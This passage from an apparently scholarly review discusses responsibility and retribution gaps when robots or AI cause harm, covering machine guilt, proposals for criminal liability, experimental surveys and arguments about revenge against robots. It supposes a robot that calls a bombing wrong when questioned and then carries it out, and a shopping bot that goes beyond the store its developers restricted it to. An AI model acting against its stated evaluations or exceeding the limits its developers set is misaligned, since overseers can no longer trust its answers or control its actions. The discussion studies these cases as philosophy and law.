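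Cogley argues that a robot that must tell soldiers from civilians can't rely on a fixed list of rules, because human behaviour is too varied. It has to learn from its mistakes, and people often point out moral mistakes by blaming whoever made them. Engineers will therefore want a robot that responds to blame. Cogley calls the internal state that would make this possible "machine guilt". The robot would register that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and would then change how it evaluates similar actions. It wouldn't need to be conscious to do this. He admits that such robots are a long way off but sees no barrier in principle, since a program that learns chess already becomes sensitive to considerations such as the safety of its king.

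Cogley then returns to Sparrow's aircraft and supposes that it bombs the surrendering soldiers because friendly forces had recently suffered losses in a fake surrender. In his view, someone deserves blame when the normal functions of blame apply to them. One function is to mark an act as wrong, and the bombing was wrong. Another is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge the fault. A robot with machine guilt could acknowledge its fault by reporting that it was revising its evaluations.

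Cogley grants that, strictly speaking, punishment has to harm its target, so he uses "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that condemns what it did. This could teach the robot and other robots not to repeat the act, and show the enemy that its soldiers' lives matter. If people found it unsatisfying because the robot felt no pain, Cogley would think less of their desire for punishment. He also allows that engineers might make such punishment unnecessary by building robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong.

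Retributivists could not accept that last suggestion, because they think a murderer who has already learned the lesson still deserves punishment. Cogley's reasons for punishing a robot mostly concern the good that punishment would do. If he is right, the robot could be a culprit where Danaher sees none, but nobody could make it suffer for what it did.

But getting a robot to recognise a wrong might not be enough. Suppose an army questions such a robot before a mission, and the robot answers that bombing surrendering soldiers would be wrong but then bombs them anyway.

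Culpability depends on the agent's state of mind at the time of the act, and the robot's earlier answer doesn't establish that it was taking the wrong into account while it attacked. So the answer doesn't show that the robot is more culpable, even though a person who knows that an act is wrong and does it anyway is a standard example of guilt. Cogley's argument also applies only to a robot whose moral evaluations guide its actions. An army that tested a robot only by questioning it about the laws of war could be badly misled about how it would act.

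### Convicting a machine

The law can convict a corporation without settling whether the corporation is morally responsible, and perhaps it could treat an AI system the same way. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) examine this possibility for "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person is criminally culpable.

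Abbott and Sarch open with Random Darknet Shopper, a program in a 2015 art project that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. Abbott and Sarch then imagine a program that buys necessities for college dorms. Its developers set it to use only Amazon, but it learns to shop elsewhere and buys Ecstasy, which the developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

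Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, and Abbott and Sarch consider several ways around this requirement. Courts could attribute a developer's intention to the machine, as they attribute an employee's intention to a company, but in a Hard AI Crime there may be no guilty developer. Legislators could create offences that require no guilty mind, although criminal law normally also requires a voluntary act. More speculatively, courts could infer an intention from how the machine behaves. If a car monitored a pedestrian and kept adjusting its course to make a collision more likely, a court might find that it intended to hit the pedestrian. Few robot accidents would meet that test, because a car that misreads the road isn't adjusting its course to cause a collision.

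Abbott and Sarch think there is a coherent case for punishing AI. Destroying a harmful system would cost its owner money, which would encourage owners and developers to be careful, and a conviction would publicly condemn the harm to the victim. They nevertheless reject the idea because it would require radical changes to the law, and because it might suggest that machines are actors on a par with human beings and lead people to grant them rights.

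They prefer to make a "Responsible Person" answerable for each AI system. For a commercial product, that person would normally be the manufacturer or supplier, and otherwise the owner, developer or user. The law would give this person duties of supervision and care, and neglecting those duties could be a crime. This resembles command responsibility, but it avoids the injustice that many see in Yamashita's trial, because the Responsible Person answers only for their own neglect. It would also identify someone to hold responsible in many of the non-hierarchical projects that worried Danaher.

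However, a Responsible Person who had supervised the system properly would have committed no crime, so a gap would remain when everyone had been careful. Abbott and Sarch consider punishing the Responsible Person even then, perhaps only with fines, but have "serious reservations" about it. They add that there had been no high-profile Hard AI Crimes as of 2019.

### Living with the gap

Some gaps may not need closing. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Cogley discusses, compare autonomous weapons to bridges. If engineers rightly design a bridge to survive a 500-year storm and a 1,000-year storm destroys it, nobody is to blame. On this view, an army may use a robot that endangers non-combatants less than human soldiers would, provided the risk is as low as technology allows. Cogley accepts this for present weapons but not for robots that make moral choices, because a soldier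 who commits a war crime is to blame no matter how good the army's training was.

Danaher's 2022 paper on tragic choices goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. When every option involves a serious moral loss, he argues, people may pretend that the choice was easy, leave it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt. Leaving it to another person only moves the burden. A machine could spare everyone that burden, but only if society accepts that nobody will be responsible for the result.

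This may be a good reason to let a machine decide which patient gets a ventilator. It doesn't apply to Matthias's robot dog, because running into a child is not a choice between two moral losses. Even in the hospital, the machine spares the doctors the guilt, but the family of the patient who dies may still want someone to blame.

Köhler's *Instrumental Robots* (2020) leaves less room for a gap. He accepts Nyholm's view that people supervise these machines, but he thinks people use them as instruments rather than collaborate with them. People are then responsible for what happens in the same way as when they use other instruments. This may be enough to answer Matthias, who thought that learning machines had broken the link between the user and the harm. But people can use an instrument with reasonable care and still hurt someone. If the robot dog runs into a neighbour's child, Köhler's view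 may make its owners responsible for using it, but it doesn't follow that they deserve punishment.

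## Do people want to punish robots, and should that desire be satisfied?

In an episode of the British sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, the hotel owner Basil Fawlty shouts at his broken-down car and thrashes it with a branch. Danaher uses the scene to illustrate an objection to his own argument. If people treat robots as human, they may be content to punish the robot, in which case no desire for retribution goes unmet.

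Some evidence supports the objection. Danaher cites a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds, in which people were more willing to hold a delivery robot responsible when it had more autonomy. Perhaps people will blame the makers of simple robots and blame sophisticated robots themselves, so they will always have someone or something to blame. But the participants also blamed the robot less when it explained what it was doing, and in another study people held robots less responsible when the robots looked less human. Danaher points out that neither a robot's looks nor its explanations should affect whether it deserves blame.

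Danaher also doubts that people's tendency to blame humanlike robots will extend to the robots that do the most harm. A company that makes robot carers may want them to look human so that patients feel comfortable, but nobody needs a humanoid car or military drone. The law could force manufacturers to build robots that people find easy to blame, but Danaher thinks people would then be tricking themselves into thinking they had found a culprit. He warns that manufacturers might also build such robots unprompted, to avoid blame themselves. For example, a company that knew its delivery robot had faulty brakes might give it a face and a name so that people would blame the robot.

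If punishing robots satisfied people, Danaher would have to give up his prediction that their desire to punish will go unfulfilled. But the retribution gap would remain, because the robot would be a scapegoat. Experiments could test whether punishing a robot satisfies people.

### What the experiments measured

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 US residents. Each participant read about an offence in medicine or war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. Participants wanted an average punishment of 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for humans, on a four-point scale that seems to have run from 0 to 3. They disagreed more about machines than about humans, and a significant number wanted no punishment for the machine.

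Before reading the case, participants in the machine groups rated what punishing a machine could achieve. On a five-point scale with zero in the middle, their average was −0.89 for retribution and −0.75 for deterring the machine from reoffending. They were more hopeful that a machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55). After reading the case, they rated the machine as only slightly aware of what it had done, yet on average they wanted some punishment for it, even though they had doubted that punishing a machine would work as retribution.

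In a study by Lima and colleagues, participants who thought punishing a machine would achieve retribution wanted more punishment (a correlation of 0.28), as did those who thought it would deter (0.34). Participants who thought a machine could learn from its mistakes wanted no more punishment than those who didn't (−0.02). These figures count against Lima and colleagues' suggestion that people may mainly want to reform the machine.

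Lima and colleagues say their results agree with Danaher's retribution gap, but they tested only part of his argument. Their cases described offences but left out much of the background a court would consider. Participants also wanted to punish the people and companies behind the machine, perhaps because they assumed someone had been careless. Researchers could test the argument better by telling participants that everyone involved had taken every reasonable precaution, then asking whether they still wanted to punish someone.

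Kneer and Christen based their experiment on Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Their final sample was 307 people from the United States, Japan and Germany, after exclusions for reasons such as failing an attention check or answering too fast. In their version, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombs the soldiers instead. About half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and the rest read that it was EMEX2, an autonomous AI system. Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both cases. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

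In their 2023 draft, Kneer and Christen report that participants held the robot pilot much less responsible than the human one, by about 0.9 standard deviations. The difference was largest in Germany and smallest in the United States. The robot's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. Participants held the general more responsible for sending the robot pilot than for sending the human one, by about 0.65 standard deviations. When they averaged the ratings for pilot and general, Kneer and Christen found no significant difference between the robot and human cases. Their sample was large enough to detect a moderate difference but could have missed a small one.

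People seem to think that responsibility remains when a robot replaces the pilot, and they assign some of it to the general and some to the robot. But they hold the general who sends the robot less responsible than a human pilot who drops the bomb, so a commander who wants a war crime committed might prefer to send a robot.

Kneer and Christen take the results as support for Danaher's claim about the desire to assign retributive blame. But they measured judgments of responsibility and didn't ask whether participants wanted to punish anyone. Someone can hold the general largely responsible for trusting an unreliable weapon and want the army to dismiss him rather than imprison him. The ratings also don't show that participants were wrong about the general. Nyholm thinks people are responsible for the machines they supervise, so he could say that participants were right to blame the general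 more.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam ran a series of experiments on whether punishing a machine feels like justice. Their participants saw machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it, but felt less satisfied that justice had been done than participants who punished humans. Later experiments replicated some of these findings. The lower satisfaction fits Danaher's suspicion that people who blame robots will tend to be dissatisfied with the result. It also weakens the objection from Basil Fawlty but doesn't refute it, because less satisfaction than usual may still be better than none.

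Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response to harm by AI leaves victims and the public dissatisfied. They review existing research rather than running an experiment, and argue that almost nobody has studied what punishment the public expects. In one study they describe, by Ferdig and Mishra, participants received an unfair share of some money and learned that a computer program had cheated them. They gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, and only later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it. People's answers in a survey may therefore differ from what they do when angry.

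A satisfaction gap can arise even when somebody deserves punishment. Suppose a developer knowingly releases a dangerous medical program, a patient dies and a court rightly sends the developer to prison. There is no retribution gap, but the patient's family may feel cheated if they wanted the program punished too. It's also unclear what would count as punishing a program. Ungless and colleagues doubt that the public would regard deleting a program as harming it.

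### Revenge as a service to victims

In *Revenge against Robots*, the legal scholar Christina Mulligan (2018) thinks the law should sometimes give such victims what they want. She imagines a driver hitting a pedestrian in a society where a public fund quickly pays victims at least as much as a court would have awarded. The driver leaves and perhaps never thinks about the accident again. Mulligan expects the pedestrian to feel a nagging frustration despite the money. She thinks the pedestrian lacks satisfaction, by which she means the restoration of the victim's standing in relation to the wrongdoer. Revenge is one way to get it and, unlike retribution, involves the victim's personal desire.

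Mulligan's main example is a gardening robot that learns. One day it starts breaking the ground-floor windows of an apartment building instead of pruning the bushes. Other robots of the same kind don't do this, and the programmers can't explain it. Mulligan argues that the makers could not reasonably have foreseen the damage, and that the robot is the best answer to what caused it. A resident angry with the robot is therefore no more confused than someone angry with a dog for biting the mailman.

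Mulligan argues that we should punish robots if doing so turns out to help the people they have hurt, whether or not the robots are guilty. In her view, a robot is either as blameworthy as a human being or like a rock, which neither deserves nor fails to deserve any kind of treatment, and in either case its moral status gives us no reason to spare it.

Mulligan wants the punishment to be official. In one study she cites, revenge satisfied people when the offender both suffered and understood why. A robot may not be able to show that it understands, so a court or the public has to acknowledge the wrong in its place. Her favourite model is noxal surrender, an early medieval practice in which an animal or object that had caused serious damage or death was handed over to the victim or the victim's family. Under this model, the residents could put the gardening robot to work for themselves or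 smash it with a baseball bat.

But the robot belongs to somebody, and its owner may have done nothing wrong. Mulligan compares the problem to civil asset forfeiture, which lets the state take property used in a crime, even from an innocent owner. She agrees with critics that forfeiture is unjust, but she thinks robots are different because they act for themselves, unlike a car that a criminal uses. The law already allows officials to kill dangerous dogs against their owners' wishes. The threat of losing a robot would also encourage owners to train it carefully, and they could insure against the loss. If the robot were unique or very expensive, a court could order its code examined or its memory erased instead.

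The comparison with dogs supports only part of her argument. The California law she cites lets officials destroy a vicious dog when releasing it would seriously threaten the public. That reasoning justifies taking away a robot that will go on breaking windows, but not destroying one that engineers have already repaired merely because the residents would enjoy it. The owner also loses just as much whether or not the robot is more than a tool. It would be fairer for a public fund or the manufacturer's insurer to buy the robot from its owner before the residents get it.

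Mulligan acknowledges that her argument also depends on whether revenge on robots helps victims. Carlsmith and colleagues, whom she cites, found in 2008 that revenge can prolong people's bad feelings because it keeps them thinking about the offender. Eng and Yam's results are discouraging too, but they compare punishing a machine with punishing a human. When no human deserves punishment, punishing the robot should instead be compared with leaving it alone, or with holding a public hearing where the victims can describe what happened to them. Mulligan cites research in which people who told their stories in court felt better about the outcome, even though they tended to receive less money. If a hearing helps on its own, victims don't need to attack the robot.

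### Kraaijeveld's case for restraint

The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, thinks people should learn not to act on the desire. He relies on a debunking argument, which tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. He takes it from the philosopher Isaac Wiegman and applies it to robots. It runs roughly as follows:

1. When a robot hurts someone, people have the intuition that somebody should suffer for it.
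2. This intuition is retributive. It presents punishment as having a value that doesn't come from its consequences, such as deterring others.
3. Emotions such as anger produce the intuition. An angry person wants to hit back without first working out what good it will do.
4. But anger evolved because hitting back did have good consequences for those who did it.
5. So people would have the intuition whether or not punishment had any value apart from its consequences.
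6. The intuition is therefore no evidence that punishment has such a value, and it can't justify punishing anyone.

The argument removes a reason for believing in retribution but doesn't prove the belief false. Similarly, a stopped clock that reads three gives no reason to think it is three o'clock, though it may be. Kraaijeveld accepts that some other argument might justify retribution.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. Anger could have protected people from thieves even if no thief ever deserved to suffer, so the fact that people can trust their eyesight, which also evolved because of its good consequences, doesn't show that they can trust this intuition. Seeing a cliff edge helps people survive only because the cliff is really there. A retributivist could reply that anger works best when people aim it at those who meant to do harm, and so picks out roughly the right people. That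 may be so, but it doesn't show that those people deserve to suffer, because they may simply be the ones whom it is most useful to deter.

As Kraaijeveld says, the argument applies to retributive intuitions in general, not just those about robots. He hardly needs it to show that a programmer who took every precaution shouldn't be punished, because retributivists already oppose punishing blameless people.

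Danaher loses little if Kraaijeveld's argument succeeds. Retributivist philosophers he cites who rely on intuition would need better grounds, but the gap requires only that people want retribution and that nobody deserves the punishment. Explaining where people's anger came from doesn't make them less angry. Kraaijeveld concedes this when he writes that people may be left with an unsatisfied desire for retribution whatever the correct theory of punishment is. Despite his title, he leaves the gap in place and debunks only the idea that the desire justifies punishment.

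Kraaijeveld is more persuasive about the danger of acting on the desire to punish. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans, slashed their tyres, or braked hard in front of them. The vans belonged to Waymo, which had nothing to do with the crash. They were also a different model from Uber's car and presumably had different backup drivers. Kraaijeveld thinks the attacks look like moral scapegoating, but cautions that nobody can be certain of the motives. The attackers may have feared the vans or resented a company for testing them on local streets. Even if they did want retribution, the attacks are weak evidence of what people do when there is no culprit, because at least one person was at fault for Herzberg's death.

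To prevent such behaviour, Kraaijeveld borrows a technique from research on implicit bias, prejudice that people act on without intending to. People rehearse an if-then plan until it becomes automatic. For robots, the plan would be that if they learn a robot has caused harm and can't identify a target for blame, they will think that retribution is not the appropriate response. Kraaijeveld offers no evidence that this works on people who are angry about an injury. It might stop them from slashing tyres but leave them as angry as before, in which case it would reduce the harm from the retribution gap without closing the gap.

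The wording of the plan is also risky, because people with this habit may stop looking too early when a company has hidden a defect. Kraaijeveld partly guards against this in a footnote, suggesting that people first make a plan to look for someone to blame. But an injured pedestrian can't inspect a company's records, so the habit would be safe only after a competent investigation.

Kraaijeveld's debunking argument doesn't apply to Mulligan's view, because she justifies revenge by the good it does for victims and not by what the robot deserves. Suppose an investigation has cleared the makers of the gardening robot and its owner has sold it to a public fund. If smashing it would really make the residents feel better, Kraaijeveld's argument gives them no reason not to. But making them feel better wouldn't justify sending a blameless programmer to prison, because the programmer, unlike the robot,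 would suffer.
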